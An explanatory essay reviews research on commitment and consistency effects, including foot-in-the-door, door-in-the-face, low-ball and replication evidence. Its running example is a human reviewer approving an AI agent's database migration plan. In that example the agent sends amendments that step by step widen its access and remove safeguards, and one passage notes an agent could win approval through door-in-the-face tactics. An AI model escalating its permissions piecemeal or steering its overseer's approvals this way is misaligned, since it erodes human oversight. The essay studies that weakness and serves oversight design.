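# Commitment and consistency effects on people who approve changes in sequence

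## What it means for an earlier approval to bias a later one

Commitment and consistency effects are changes in a person's decisions that come from something they have already agreed to, chosen, said or paid for. Social psychologists have mostly studied them by asking strangers for favours, while researchers on management and judgment have looked for them in investment decisions, forecasts and evaluations. The best-known claim, the foot-in-the-door effect, is that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. Related claims concern people who accept a deal and then see its terms worsen, people who go along with a demand that grows gradually, and people who keep funding a failing project because they chose it or because so much money has already gone into it.

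These claims are relevant to a common task, approving a plan and then deciding whether to accept each successive change to it. When the plan comes from an AI agent (a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools), the approval may be the main safeguard. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building such systems, recommends that, for the riskiest uses, a human expert approve the agent's plan before any of it runs.

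### A plan and its five amendments

Suppose a company wants to move its customer records from an old database to a new system. An AI agent writes a plan for the move: a two-hour outage on a Saturday night, read-only access to the old database, a full comparison of old and new records afterwards. The reviewer (the person who decides whether a plan or a change to it may go ahead) reads the plan and approves it. Over the next few days the agent sends her five amendments, that is, proposed changes to the plan she has already approved:

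1. The outage will last nine hours instead of two.
2. The agent will have the right to change records in the old database as well as read them.
3. An outside contractor's tool will reformat the addresses, so customer data will leave the company's own servers.
4. The agent will compare a 1% sample of old and new records instead of all of them.
5. The company will delete the old database one day after the move instead of ninety days after.

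Each amendment comes with a reason, and none is absurd by itself. Together, they let an agent with write access damage the records, and there is a fair chance that nobody will notice before the only other copy is gone. A reviewer who saw the final version on the first day might well have refused it.

Reviewers can misjudge a plan even when it is never amended. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a user study of AI assistants, started from the hypothesis that taking part in planning would give people better calibrated trust, meaning reliance that rises or falls with the evidence of a system's reliability. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, however, reports that involving users in planning does not consistently improve the plans, and that a "convincingly wrong" plan can mislead them. A sequence of amendments might add a separate error, one that would appear even if the reviewer judged every document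 competently on first sight.

### The commitment effect as a difference

To isolate that error, compare two reviewers facing amendment *k*. One approved the plan and all the earlier amendments herself. The other takes over the file from a colleague who approved them. Both know the same things. The commitment effect is the difference between their chances of saying yes:

$$C_k = P(\text{yes to } k \mid \text{she approved the earlier ones}) - P(\text{yes to } k \mid \text{someone else approved them})$$

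If reviewers who approved the first four amendments would approve the fifth 70% of the time, and reviewers who didn't would approve it 55% of the time, the commitment effect is 15 percentage points. The effect could also be negative, if people who have already conceded a lot grow wary. A positive effect does not by itself measure harm, because it may raise approvals of good and bad amendments alike. To measure harm, an experimenter has to include amendments she knows are unsound.

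To be "equally informed", the reviewer who inherits the file needs the same documents and the same time with them. She should also have read as many amendments. Otherwise the comparison mixes commitment with habituation, which is a weaker response to an item that comes from having seen many like it. Even then the two situations differ a little, because a reviewer can treat a colleague's approval as a recommendation in a way she wouldn't treat her own. That would make the inheriting reviewer more likely to approve, so the commitment effect would look smaller than it is.

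Much of the research makes related comparisons, which isolate other effects, rather than this exact one. In one, some reviewers get the five amendments one at a time and others get all five as a package, with an identical end state. A difference between the groups shows that splitting up the amendments matters, but not why, because reviewers who get them one at a time have also had more dealings with the agent and have judged each change against a baseline that had already moved.

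Another comparison varies how much the company has already spent. The fourth amendment arrives after either $20,000 or $400,000 of work, with the same remaining cost and expected benefit. Money that nobody can recover should not affect the choice, so any difference in approvals reflects the influence of past spending. Remaining cost and expected benefit are hard to keep equal, because a project on which the company has spent $400,000 is usually closer to completion, which is a good reason to continue.

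The last comparison is between people who have already stated a judgment and people who have not. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) ran a particularly clean version of it in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*. They asked 108 researchers to review a fake computer science paper. The control group saw an animated graphic in which the paper's method improved on its baseline by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The experimental group saw a single frozen frame, which showed an improvement of only 0.02 points, and scored the paper. The experimenters then blamed a technical error, which gave reviewers no reason to mark the authors down for a mistake. They showed these reviewers the working animation and let them revise their scores. By the end, both groups had seen the same paper, but only the experimental group had already scored the weaker version.

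The frozen frame lowered the first scores. For the rating of the paper's evaluation, a randomly chosen control score had a 64% chance of being higher than a randomly chosen experimental one, where 50% would mean no difference. After the revision, the figure was 49% for that rating and 50% for the overall score, so the study detected no effect of the first judgment on the revised one. With 108 participants, it could have missed a small effect. Scoring a stranger's paper also commits a reviewer to less than approving a migration that is already under way. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an earlier approval must bias a later one.

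### Why a rising approval rate does not prove bias

A company's logs might show that a reviewer approved few of an agent's proposals in the spring and nearly all of them by autumn. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found rising approval of AI-written code, but had no direct measure of whether the code had improved. The rise could therefore reflect either bias from earlier approvals or reviewers learning correctly from experience.

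The oldest piece of mathematics on the subject is enough to show this. Suppose the agent proposed eight amendments on earlier projects, and later checks found all eight sound. How likely is the ninth to be sound? Let *p* be the unknown long-run share of sound amendments, and suppose the reviewer begins with a uniform prior, meaning that she treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of eight sound amendments in a row is *p*⁸. Averaged over all values of *p*, that comes to 1/9. The chance of nine in a row comes to 1/10. The chance of a ninth given the first eight is the ratio of the two:

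$$\frac{1/10}{1/9} = \frac{9}{10}$$

After *n* sound amendments and no unsound ones, the reviewer's probability that the next one is sound is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). It starts at 1/2 and rises to 4/5 after three sound amendments and 9/10 after eight. This formula is Laplace's rule of succession, and Zabell traces its long history in *The Rule of Succession* (1989).

Suppose she has a fixed standard: she approves an amendment if the chance that it is sound is at least 85%, and otherwise sends it back for more evidence. She later learns whether each amendment was sound, including those she sent back. As long as they keep turning out sound, she will send back the first five and approve every one from the sixth onwards, so her approval rate will rise from 0% to 100% without any bias.

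Other figures besides 9/10 are also defensible. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) compares the uniform prior with one recommended by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which gives more weight to extreme values of *p* and yields 94% after eight sound cases. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses a third option, which starts with a 50% chance that every case is sound and yields 99%. The gap widens when the reviewer looks further ahead. The chance that all five amendments to the migration plan are sound is 9/14, or about 64%, on Laplace's rule and about 96% on Haldane's. So an outsider cannot call a high approval rate irrational without knowing what the reviewer believed at the start.

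The calculation also has limits that matter for the migration plan. It counts amendments that turned out sound, not amendments the reviewer approved. If she approved eight and never learned how they turned out, the rule still puts the probability that the next one is sound at 1/2. The calculation assumes what Zabell calls exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases makes no difference to their probability. Amendments that become more drastic over time break that assumption, so eight harmless changes to a schedule are weak evidence about a ninth that deletes the backup.

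Real trust does not follow Laplace's rule exactly either. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) models a person's trust in a robot with the same family of probability distributions, updated after each task, but notes that bad experiences usually weigh more than good ones. The definition of the commitment effect still holds, because the colleague who inherits the file has the same record and is entitled to the same 9/10 estimate. Rational learning therefore cancels out when we take the difference between the two reviewers' judgments.

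### Those who agreed first may be the agreeable ones

A second innocent explanation for a run of approvals is a change in who is still being counted. Suppose that out of 100 reviewers, 50 are lenient and have a 90% chance of approving any amendment, while 50 are strict and have a 30% chance. Nobody's past decisions affect their later ones. On the first amendment, 60 people say yes, 45 of them lenient and 15 strict. If we count only the people who have approved everything so far, the approval rate over five amendments is 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%. The rate rises because the strict reviewers drop out, though it looks as if each yes made the next one easier.

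Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, gave the standard treatment of this problem, using employment as his example. People who have worked in the past are more likely to work in the future, either because working changes their later behaviour (true state dependence) or because they were already more likely to work (spurious state dependence). He pictured each person drawing balls from their own urn, where a red ball means that the event happens. If the urns differ from the start and never change, past draws predict future draws without affecting them. If the urns start out identical and each red draw adds more red balls, drawing red makes later red draws more likely.

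Following the same person over time helps because one can compare her with herself, but her circumstances may still change between decisions. Another of Heckman's urns has some of its contents swapped at random after each draw, whatever the result, so recent draws predict the next one better than old draws do. A reviewer who is rushed in March and has time again in May is somewhat like this urn. In Heckman's data on married women, past work did affect later work among those past their childbearing years, but methods that controlled badly for differences between people dramatically overstated the effect.

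In an experiment, a better remedy is to assign people at random to face the earlier request or not, and then count everyone asked, including those who refused. Of the 100 reviewers above, 60% approve the second amendment, the same as in a fresh group that never saw the first one, so the false effect disappears. But counting everyone also dilutes a real effect. If approving the first amendment adds 10 points among the 60 who said yes and changes nothing among the 40 who refused, the difference for the whole group is only 6 points. Some researchers avoid most of this dilution by choosing a first request that hardly anyone turns down. In *To comply or not comply*, a field experiment on the foot-in-the-door effect, researchers first asked 30 people to answer eight survey questions, a request small enough to make a yes virtually certain. They asked another 32 to answer fifty, enough to make a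 no virtually certain. Both groups then received a medium-sized request, with few people lost to self-selection in either group.

### How to read the numbers

A control group goes through everything except the thing being tested. Burger and Caputo (2015) describe an experiment in which the experimenter asked some participants to answer 25 maths questions and then raised the number to 75, while the control group heard only the request for 75. When the outcome is a yes or a no, the natural measure is the difference in percentage points. A rise from 40% to 50% is ten points, though it may appear in an abstract as a 25% increase.

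For outcomes on a scale, researchers often report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). With bell-shaped scores, a *d* of 0.5 means that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the other about 64% of the time, and a *d* of 0.2 means about 56%. The frozen graphic in the peer-review experiment produced a *d* of roughly 0.5. The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together, and its square is the share of variation they have in common. For two groups of equal size, an *r* of 0.25 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.5, and an *r* of 0.10 to a *d* of about 0.2.

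Published effects tend to be too large because journals prefer statistically significant results, which would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. This preference is the main source of publication bias, and small studies make the exaggeration worse. With 30 people in each group and about half of them saying yes, a difference has to reach roughly 25 percentage points to be significant. If the true effect is 10 points, every significant result in the right direction will be at least two and a half times the true size.

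One defence is preregistration, in which researchers file their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting the data, as Liu and colleagues did, so they cannot pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. In a registered report, other scientists also review the design and planned analysis before data collection starts, and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. A direct replication repeats an earlier study, following the original procedure as closely as possible.

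*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated, meaning that the retest gave a significant result with the original pattern. The median *r* fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some of that drop was to be expected, because the project selected only positive findings. Still, it is reasonable to keep a drop of this size in mind when a classic experiment with a few dozen participants reports a dramatic effect.

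A meta-analysis pools many studies statistically, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. It is more precise than any single study, but its result depends on which studies are included and how they are counted. Burger and Caputo, for example, counted two pairs of conditions from one experiment as two studies and left out variations that tested something extra. Pooling also carries over any exaggeration in the original results. Of the thirteen criteria for success that the replication project applied to its own data, combining each original study with its repeat gave the highest success rate, 74.8% of papers.

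## Agreeing to a small request first: the foot-in-the-door experiments

The claim that agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one goes back to two experiments that the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966 as *Compliance Without Pressure*. They asked people for a small favour, later asked for a large one, and compared the answers with those of people who heard only the large request. They called the technique foot-in-the-door and measured its effect across everyone who received the small request, including those who refused it.

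### The household survey

The first experiment took place over the telephone. A caller from a supposed consumer organisation rang housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked each of them whether five or six men could come to her home for about two hours, go through her cupboards and list all the household products. There were four groups of 36 women, and they differed in what had happened three days before:

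- The caller had asked the first group to answer a few questions about the soaps they used, and had put the questions to those who agreed.
- The caller had asked the second group the same thing, but had told those who agreed that this was only a sign-up and that the questions would come another time.
- The third group had heard a description of the organisation and no request.
- The fourth group had received no call.

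In the first group, 19 women (52.8%) agreed to let the men in, compared with 12 (33.3%) in the second, 10 (27.8%) in the third and 8 (22.2%) in the fourth.

The gap of 31 percentage points between the first and fourth groups would rarely arise by chance, but it may only show that people are more willing to agree to a request from an organisation they have dealt with before. Freedman and Fraser included the third group to test this explanation, and the evidence from that comparison is weaker. The gap between the first and third groups was 25 points. With the correction for small samples that researchers commonly applied at the time, a gap of that size between groups this small has a *p*-value (the chance of a gap at least that large if there were no effect) of about 0.055, just above the 5% threshold for significance.

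About a third of the women refused to answer the soap questions, though retellings tend to say that nearly everyone answered them. None of those who refused agreed to the second request. So of the 36 women in the first group, roughly 24 answered the questions, and 19 of those, almost 80%, later accepted the visit. Freedman and Fraser rightly counted all 36 when they compared the groups, because the women who answered were already the more obliging ones.

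Including women who refused the soap questions may have hidden part of the effect. Suppose a third of the fourth group would also have refused the questions, and would have refused the visit too. Then the eight acceptances in that group came from about 24 women willing to answer the questions, a rate of 33%, and answering them raised acceptance among such women by about 46 points, not 31. But this assumes that refusing the questions had no effect on whether women accepted the visit. If refusing made some women more determined to turn down the visit, the small request raised acceptance among some women and lowered it among others, and 31 points is the net effect.

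The procedure was also flawed because the caller knew which group each woman belonged to. A slightly warmer tone or a longer pause before accepting a refusal could have changed a few women's answers, which would matter because the difference between the first and third groups is only nine people.

The second group most resembles reviewers, who give permission for work that somebody else does, but its result is almost uninformative. Its acceptance rate did not differ significantly from any other group's. The rate was 11 percentage points higher than among women who had received no earlier call, but the data fit any true difference between about −9 and +32 points reasonably well. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 11 points, Freedman and Fraser would have needed about 250 women per group.

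A foot-in-the-door difference can reflect learning as well as commitment. Women who had answered the soap questions had learned that the organisation asked what it said it would ask and then went away, so they could reasonably trust it slightly more after that. The effect of such learning cancels out when comparing two equally informed reviewers, but not in these experiments, because the women who didn't get the first call had no chance to learn this.

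### The billboard

The second experiment dealt with this problem better. A different person, with no apparent connection to the first, made the second request two weeks later. That person asked homeowners to allow a large sign urging careful driving in their front yards, where it would block much of the view of the house. Four groups had earlier received a small request to either display a little sign or sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful.

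| Earlier request | People in the group | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|---|
| Small sign about safe driving | 25 | 76.0% |
| Petition about safe driving | 23 | 47.8% |
| Small sign about keeping California beautiful | 21 | 47.6% |
| Petition about keeping California beautiful | 19 | 47.4% |
| None | 24 | 16.7% |

The famous 76% figure comes from the group whose two requests were most alike. The result for the last petition group is more surprising. Two weeks earlier, a different person had approached them about a different cause, one that might have turned them against ugly signs in front yards. Yet they accepted the sign almost three times as often as people with no earlier request. If that result is right, the effect does not depend on wanting to please a particular person or on seeing the second request as a continuation of the first.

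Freedman and Fraser didn't report how many people accepted the small sign, according to a post on the site of the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning, though many accounts say almost everyone did. They analysed everyone they had approached, whether or not the person had agreed to the small request, and reported only that agreement to it was about the same across the groups. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper how many of the 76% had accepted the small sign.

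Another weakness of the design is that Freedman and Fraser assigned whole blocks of houses to a condition, so next-door neighbours usually received the same treatment. Neighbours tend to have similar incomes, similar yards and the same traffic going past, and they may talk to each other about the person who came round with a sign. Their answers therefore provide less information than those of people picked independently. If each block supplied five answers and neighbours' answers correlated at 0.1, the 112 people in the experiment would provide about as much information as 80 people picked independently. The difference between 76% and 17% would still be clearly significant, but the *p*-value for the difference between 47.8% and 16.7%, taken alone, would rise from about 0.02 to slightly above 0.05.

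### What happened when others tried it

Hundreds of foot-in-the-door experiments have followed, many of them about charity. Pliner and colleagues (1974) asked residents of a small town to wear a sticker for a cancer campaign. When collectors came the next day, the people with stickers gave more generously than others. Nobody had refused the sticker, so self-selection does not explain the difference. Schwarzwald, Bizman and Raz (1983) asked people to sign a petition in favour of funding a social club for disabled people. Almost everyone signed, and two weeks later those who had been asked were more likely to give money.

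Three meta-analyses in the 1980s pooled the early work, and all three found an effect much smaller than the original one. Beaman and colleagues (1983) concluded that the effect was real but weak, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) found a correlation below 0.2 even under favourable conditions. Fern, Monroe and Avila (1986) found a modest average effect, whether the same person or different people made the two requests. In all three, the delay between requests and the difficulty of the first one seemed to matter little.

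For comparison, the difference between the first and fourth groups in the household survey corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32, and the result for the 76% group in the billboard experiment corresponds to about 0.59. If around half of people agree, a correlation of 0.15 would mean a rise of about 15 percentage points, say from 43% to 58%, which is still useful to a charity. But these analyses pooled studies that predate preregistration, so publication bias may well have inflated the average.

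*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* gives a further reason for caution. It reports a direct replication of Freedman and Fraser, carried out in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 there was an effect in Ukraine but none in Poland. In 2013 there was no significant effect in either country, and people had become less willing to agree in general. The paper also notes that no later study has found an effect as large as the original.

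These results are weak evidence that the effect existed in Ukraine and then died out. The true effect may be the same in both years, even though only one year's result was statistically significant. Falling compliance also makes an effect harder to detect, because a preliminary phone call can make little difference if hardly anyone will let a group of unknown men search the house. The researchers attribute the pattern to the procedure's closeness to real life. This is plausible for a request whose appeal depends on how much people trust unknown callers, and it suggests that the size of the effect in one setting can't be assumed to hold in another.

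Some old compliance experiments do replicate, however. *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a repeat of the classic door-in-the-face study. In this related technique, the requester makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. The experimenters approached 410 people on the University of Cologne campus with the same questions that Robert Cialdini and his colleagues had used in the United States 45 years earlier, and got almost the same pattern of results.

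Door-in-the-face is a little hard to explain with any simple theory of consistency, since the people who comply have just said no. Cialdini proposed that they see the smaller request as a concession and feel they owe one in return. Pascual and Guéguen (2005) pooled studies that had tested both techniques and found no clear difference in how well they worked. An agent might gain approval this way, without any earlier yes, by first proposing to delete the old customer database immediately and then settling for deleting it after a day.

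### Becoming the kind of person who agrees

Freedman and Fraser suggested that someone who grants the first request may come to see herself as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". Daryl Bem soon developed the idea into self-perception theory. He proposed that people often learn about their own attitudes as an outsider would, by looking at what they have done and the circumstances. If a woman goes to the opera and nobody paid or forced her to go, she concludes that she must like it, whereas we normally think that she goes because she likes it. In his theory, the foot-in-the-door effect occurs because a woman who answers some questions for a stranger finds no outside reason for having done so, concludes that she is a helpful person, and acts like one when the next stranger rings.

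Some of the evidence that people once cited for the wider theory has failed to replicate. Strack, Martin and Stepper (1988) reported that cartoons seemed funnier to people who held a pen between their teeth, which forces the face into something like a smile. Seventeen laboratories repeated the experiment for a joint report in 2016 and found practically no difference. But the theory also predicts that the foot-in-the-door effect should be weaker when people have an obvious outside reason for agreeing to the first request, which is easy to test separately.

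Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir (1979) tested whether offering money changes the foot-in-the-door effect. They phoned people to ask for a five-minute conversation about pedestrian safety, and offered half of them $1.50. Two days later a different caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of people who had heard only the second request, 45% agreed, compared with 64.3% of those who had received the first request without an offer of money and 33.3% of those who had been offered money. Uranowitz (1975) varied the reason for a favour. He asked women in supermarkets to watch his shopping bag while he looked for either a lost wallet or a lost dollar bill. Each woman then saw someone else drop a parcel. With no earlier request, 35% told the stranger about the parcel, compared with 45% after the wallet story and 80% after the dollar story, which gave a much weaker reason for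 helping.

Both patterns support the theory, which predicted them, but the money experiment has a competing explanation. Someone who has just heard that five minutes of her time is worth $1.50 may think 25 unpaid minutes is a poor offer. That would explain why the paid group agreed less often than the group that received no first request. If payment had only prevented self-perception, the two groups should have agreed at the same rate.

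If self-perception explains the effect, refusing a first request should make people less likely to agree to a second, since a person who says no might conclude that she is not the helpful type. In *To comply or not comply*, people were first asked to answer either eight or fifty survey questions, and then a different organisation asked them to answer thirty. Compared with people who heard only the thirty-question request, those who had faced the easy request first agreed more often and those who had faced the hard one agreed less often. In door-in-the-face, refusing makes people more compliant, but there the same person comes straight back with a concession, whereas a new caller from a new organisation has conceded nothing. The result fits self-perception, but it fits other accounts equally well, such as that people who have recently refused a fifty-question survey may just be tired of surveys.

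Eisenberg, Cialdini and colleagues (1987) compared children of different ages to test whether the technique depends on reasoning about oneself. Earlier research suggested that children under about seven do not draw conclusions about their future behaviour from their past behaviour, so the technique should fail with them. The experimenters gave children six coupons for toys and asked them to donate one to poor children. A day or two later, the children could either play with attractive toys or sort coloured paper for children in hospital. The earlier request made no difference at ages five and six, a nearly significant difference at seven and eight, and a clear difference at ten and eleven. This supports some role for reasoning about oneself. But older children also differ from younger ones in many other ways, including how well they understand social expectations, so comparing ages is a crude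 test of this mechanism.

### Looking for the change in self-image

All of this evidence is indirect. If self-perception explains the effect, the small request should measurably change how people see themselves, and the people who change should be the ones who then agree to the larger one. Gorassini and Olson (1995) tested this by asking participants for a few minutes of help with preparing an experiment, having them rate their own helpfulness, and then asking them to take part in a time-consuming study. The small favour raised both self-ratings and agreement, but participants who had come to see themselves as more helpful were no more likely to agree than the control group. The increase in agreement came from those whose self-image had stayed the same.

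Burger and Caldwell (2003) obtained the opposite result. While the experimenter was out of the room, a confederate posing as another participant asked people to write and sign a short statement in support of the homeless. The participants then filled in questionnaires, one of which measured how altruistic they thought they were. When a different experimenter phoned several days later to ask for help with a project for the homeless, those who had seen themselves as altruistic were more likely to agree. Dolinski (2009), in *People in a freezer*, knew of no other study that had found the whole chain from small request to self-image to later agreement. He also doubted whether the chain operates outside the laboratory. A questionnaire about altruism makes people think about whether they are altruistic, so it may itself have created the self-image.

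His main objection is about the gap between the two requests, which averaged 4.4 days in the studies that Beaman and colleagues had pooled. The theory doesn't account for the other requests people receive during those days. If agreeing to an experimenter's small request makes someone see herself as helpful, then refusing a street seller that afternoon should undo that change.

To find out how often people receive requests, Dolinski asked twelve female students in Warsaw to record every request made to them over four days. They reported an average of 9.3 requests a day and granted 76% of them. Another twelve students, half of them men, sent a text message each time someone asked them for something. They received 11.8 requests a day and granted 62%. At those rates, a person would receive about 41 to 52 other requests in the 4.4 days before the experimenter's second request, and would refuse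 about 10 to 20 of them.

The sample was tiny, and students in Warsaw in the 2000s differ from housewives in Palo Alto in 1966. The count also included trivial requests, such as asking for the time. But even if the true number were a third as high, it would be a serious problem for the idea that one phone call about soap changes a person's self-image for days. Counting only similar requests would do little to solve this problem, because nine of the first twelve students were asked to fill in a survey during those four days, and surveys are among the most common requests in foot-in-the-door studies. The billboard experiment also weakens the case for counting only similar requests, because it found an effect across different causes and tasks.

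Dolinski has also proposed a version of the theory in which the self-image has to last only a few seconds, not from one request to the next. People may do easy favours automatically, without thinking about them. They look back for guidance only when a harder request arrives, then remember the similar favour and consider what it implies about them. This version requires people to recall the earlier favour but not the requests they have refused since, and it isn't obvious why they would.

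Self-perception theory can also be defended by limiting it to some foot-in-the-door effects. Gamian-Wilk, in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, argues that changes in self-image can raise compliance, but that there are two foot-in-the-door strategies that work through different mechanisms. If so, failing to find a changed self-image in one experiment is weak evidence about another. It is also harder to predict which mechanism a new situation will trigger.

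### The wish to be consistent

A simpler theory, which doesn't involve identity, is that people dislike contradicting what they did before, perhaps because inconsistency looks bad to others or feels uncomfortable. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) built the preference-for-consistency scale, a questionnaire that measures how much people care about being consistent. They then telephoned people who had filled it in. They asked half of them to spend a minute answering three questions about television, and immediately afterwards to complete a fifty-item questionnaire. The control group received only the second request.

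Among people with a strong preference for consistency, the small request raised agreement from 50% (27 of 54) to 66% (33 of 50). Among those with a weak preference, agreement was 71% without the small request (49 of 69) and 68% with it (45 of 66). Researchers often cite this pattern, which the theory predicts, as evidence that the effect depends on a wish to be consistent.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the description implies. On a simple two-sided comparison, the rise from 50% to 66% has a *p*-value of about 0.10. The theory also needs the two kinds of people to respond differently, and the *p*-value for that difference is about 0.13. Across the whole sample, the small request raised agreement by only 5 percentage points. Oddly, the difference between the two kinds of people came from the control group, where the consistent ones were more reluctant than everyone else. After the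 small request, both kinds agreed at almost the same rate. The request may have helped the consistent people overcome a reluctance that the others never had.

The wish to be consistent has one advantage over self-perception as an explanation, because it requires only that people remember their earlier yes when they decide, not that their self-image has changed lastingly. It fits this experiment, where the first yes was recent, better than it fits the case of people who signed a petition about scenery and were asked two weeks later to accept a road-safety sign, since refusing the sign would not contradict signing the petition.

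### Losing a reason to refuse

A third possibility is that the first favour removes a reason to refuse the second. People refuse strangers partly because they expect trouble, such as embarrassment, a hidden catch or a task that drags on. Rittle (1981) arranged for some people on their way to a psychology experiment to meet a child struggling with a vending machine. Nearly all of them helped without being asked. Afterwards, they did not rate themselves as significantly more altruistic than people who had met no child, but they thought it less likely that someone who helps a stranger would run into problems. Critics objected, fairly, that spontaneous help differs from agreeing to a request.

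The same idea can apply to excuses. Someone who has never taken part in a telephone survey can say "I don't do surveys", but loses that excuse after answering one. A reviewer loses a similar excuse when she sets a precedent. Until she approves the second amendment to the migration plan, she can say that AI agents never get permission to change records in the old database. After she approves it, she has to argue against the next change on its merits.

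Some of this would just be learning, but not when the earlier experience is irrelevant to the new request, as when a harmless conversation about soap reassures a woman about letting six men into her kitchen. A precedent is also on record, so a colleague who takes over the file can't use the same excuse to refuse. But the colleague may find it easier to reopen the question, because she can call the earlier approval a mistake without admitting to one of her own.

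Some effects don't fit any of the three explanations well. Dolinski (2000) had a man ask passers-by for directions to a street that did not exist. About a hundred metres further on, a woman asked them to watch her heavy bag while she visited a friend on the fifth floor. Those who had tried to give directions had not succeeded in helping and had no promise to keep, but 58% of them agreed to watch the bag, compared with 34% of people whom nobody had stopped before.

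Guéguen and colleagues (2013) had a woman ask men in the street to take home a 45-question survey on eating habits and post it back. When she made only this request, 30% agreed. Other men first answered eight quick questions about odd jobs around the house. Among those asked about unusual jobs, who nearly always answered no, 60% then took the survey, compared with 83% of those asked about common jobs, who nearly always answered yes. The questions had nothing to do with food, so the men had no stated opinion to be consistent with. Saying yes several times may have made them more likely to agree again.

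That last result looks worrying for anyone who approves a stream of changes, but it has two limits. The experimenters reported how many men agreed to do the survey but not how many posted it back, and politely saying yes to a stranger takes little effort. They also had no group that answered neutral questions, such as what time they usually went to bed, so it is unclear whether answering yes raised agreement, answering no lowered it, or both.

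### When the effect disappears or reverses

Burger (1999) reviewed the foot-in-the-door studies, pooling them by their conditions, and explained their mixed results as the product of several processes that can push in different directions. He found the effect most likely when people carry out the first request rather than just agree to it, when that request takes some effort, when someone tells them how helpful they are, and when the second request looks like a continuation of the first. The effect shrinks or disappears when people receive money for the first favour, which fits the experiment with the $1.50 offer. It can reverse when people learn that few others comply, because a small request then draws attention to a norm of refusing.

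The effect can also reverse when the second request comes too soon. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied whether the same person or a different one made the second request, and whether it came immediately or two days later. When the same person made it immediately, people agreed less often than the control group, who heard only that request, perhaps because someone who has just done a favour feels that it is the other side's turn and may resent being asked for more.

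We don't know how general this is. In the experiments on preference for consistency and on odd jobs around the house, one person also made both requests without a pause. Agreement rose by 5 points in the first experiment and by 30 points or more in the second. Burger's explanation may still be right, but we can't reliably use it to predict when a quick second request will annoy people.

The foot-in-the-door effect may also depend on whether people believe personality can change. *Implicit theories and compliance with the foot-in-the-door technique* (Gamian-Wilk and Lachowicz-Tabaczek, 2007) reports studies of 698 students. Among those who thought personality was fixed, the effect was significant when the requests were fairly easy. Among those who thought it could change, the effect was significant when the requests were fairly hard. The proposed reason is that the two groups judge differently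 how difficult a request is and how much it demands of them. This could be right, but a result in which the group showing the effect changes with the difficulty of the request needs a direct replication before anyone relies on it.

Some of Burger's conditions favour a strong effect on the reviewer of the migration plan, and others favour a weak one. She gives permission but carries out nothing herself. Approving plans is her job, which explains each yes and gives her little reason to conclude that she is an agreeable person. The same agent sends every amendment, sometimes within the hour. All of this favours a weak effect, or even a reversal. On the other hand, every amendment continues something she has approved, and reading the plan took real effort. Her situation also differs from these experiments, where the second request never altered what the person had agreed to in the first. Someone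 who had answered the soap questions could refuse the men at the door without leaving anything unfinished, but a reviewer who refuses an amendment may have to give up the plan she wanted.

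## When the terms get worse after agreement: the low-ball procedure

In the low-ball procedure, a requester asks for something on good terms and the other person agrees. Before that person acts, the requester adds a burden or removes a benefit and asks whether she still agrees. Saying no now means taking back her earlier yes. Foot-in-the-door experiments don't put people in this position because they involve two requests rather than one, and people have often finished with the first by the time they hear the second. An amendment that makes an approved plan more burdensome has the same form as the low-ball procedure.

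The name comes from car sales. A dealer offers a very low price, the customer takes a test drive and decides to buy, and the dealer then claims to discover that the price left something out. Many customers pay the higher price anyway, but this proves little about the effect of saying yes. By then they have also spent an afternoon at the dealership and learned that they like the car, and either could explain why they go ahead. To isolate the effect of agreement, researchers needed situations in which people had done almost nothing except agree.

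### An experiment at seven in the morning

Cialdini, Cacioppo, Bassett and Miller (1978) ran the first low-ball experiments, which Dolinski describes in *Sequential techniques of social influence*. They invited university students to take part in a psychology study. The 29 students in the control group heard at once that it would start at 7 a.m. The 34 in the low-ball group heard the starting time only after they had agreed, and the researchers then asked them to confirm that they would take part.

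In the low-ball group, 19 people (56%) said they would come and 18 (53%) came. In the control group, 9 (31%) said they would come and 7 (24%) came. Attendance is the more useful result because many compliance experiments record only whether people politely say yes to a stranger. If the procedure had no effect, a gap in attendance this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, or about 4% with the usual correction for small samples.

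In the second experiment, researchers asked students in dormitories to collect charity posters from the ground floor within the hour and put them up in their rooms. Students in the low-ball group agreed to display the posters before they learned about the trip downstairs. Six of the 10 complied, compared with 2 of the 10 who knew about the trip from the start. With groups this small, a difference of 40 percentage points could easily be chance (*p* is about 0.17).

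The third experiment removed a benefit instead of adding a burden. Students chose between two studies, A and B. B was slightly more attractive, but the researchers offered two hours of course credit for A and only one for B, and 81% chose A. The researchers then said there had been a mistake and both studies were worth one hour. When the students made their final choice, 61% still picked A, compared with 31% of a control group that had never heard of the extra credit (48 students in each group). So about three quarters of those who had chosen A stayed with it after losing the main reason for choosing it.

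In another version, the researchers pressed students hard to choose A at the start, and only 41% stayed with it. Cialdini and his colleagues concluded that the first choice has to feel free. The evidence is modest, since a 20-point gap between groups of about 48 is borderline statistically significant.

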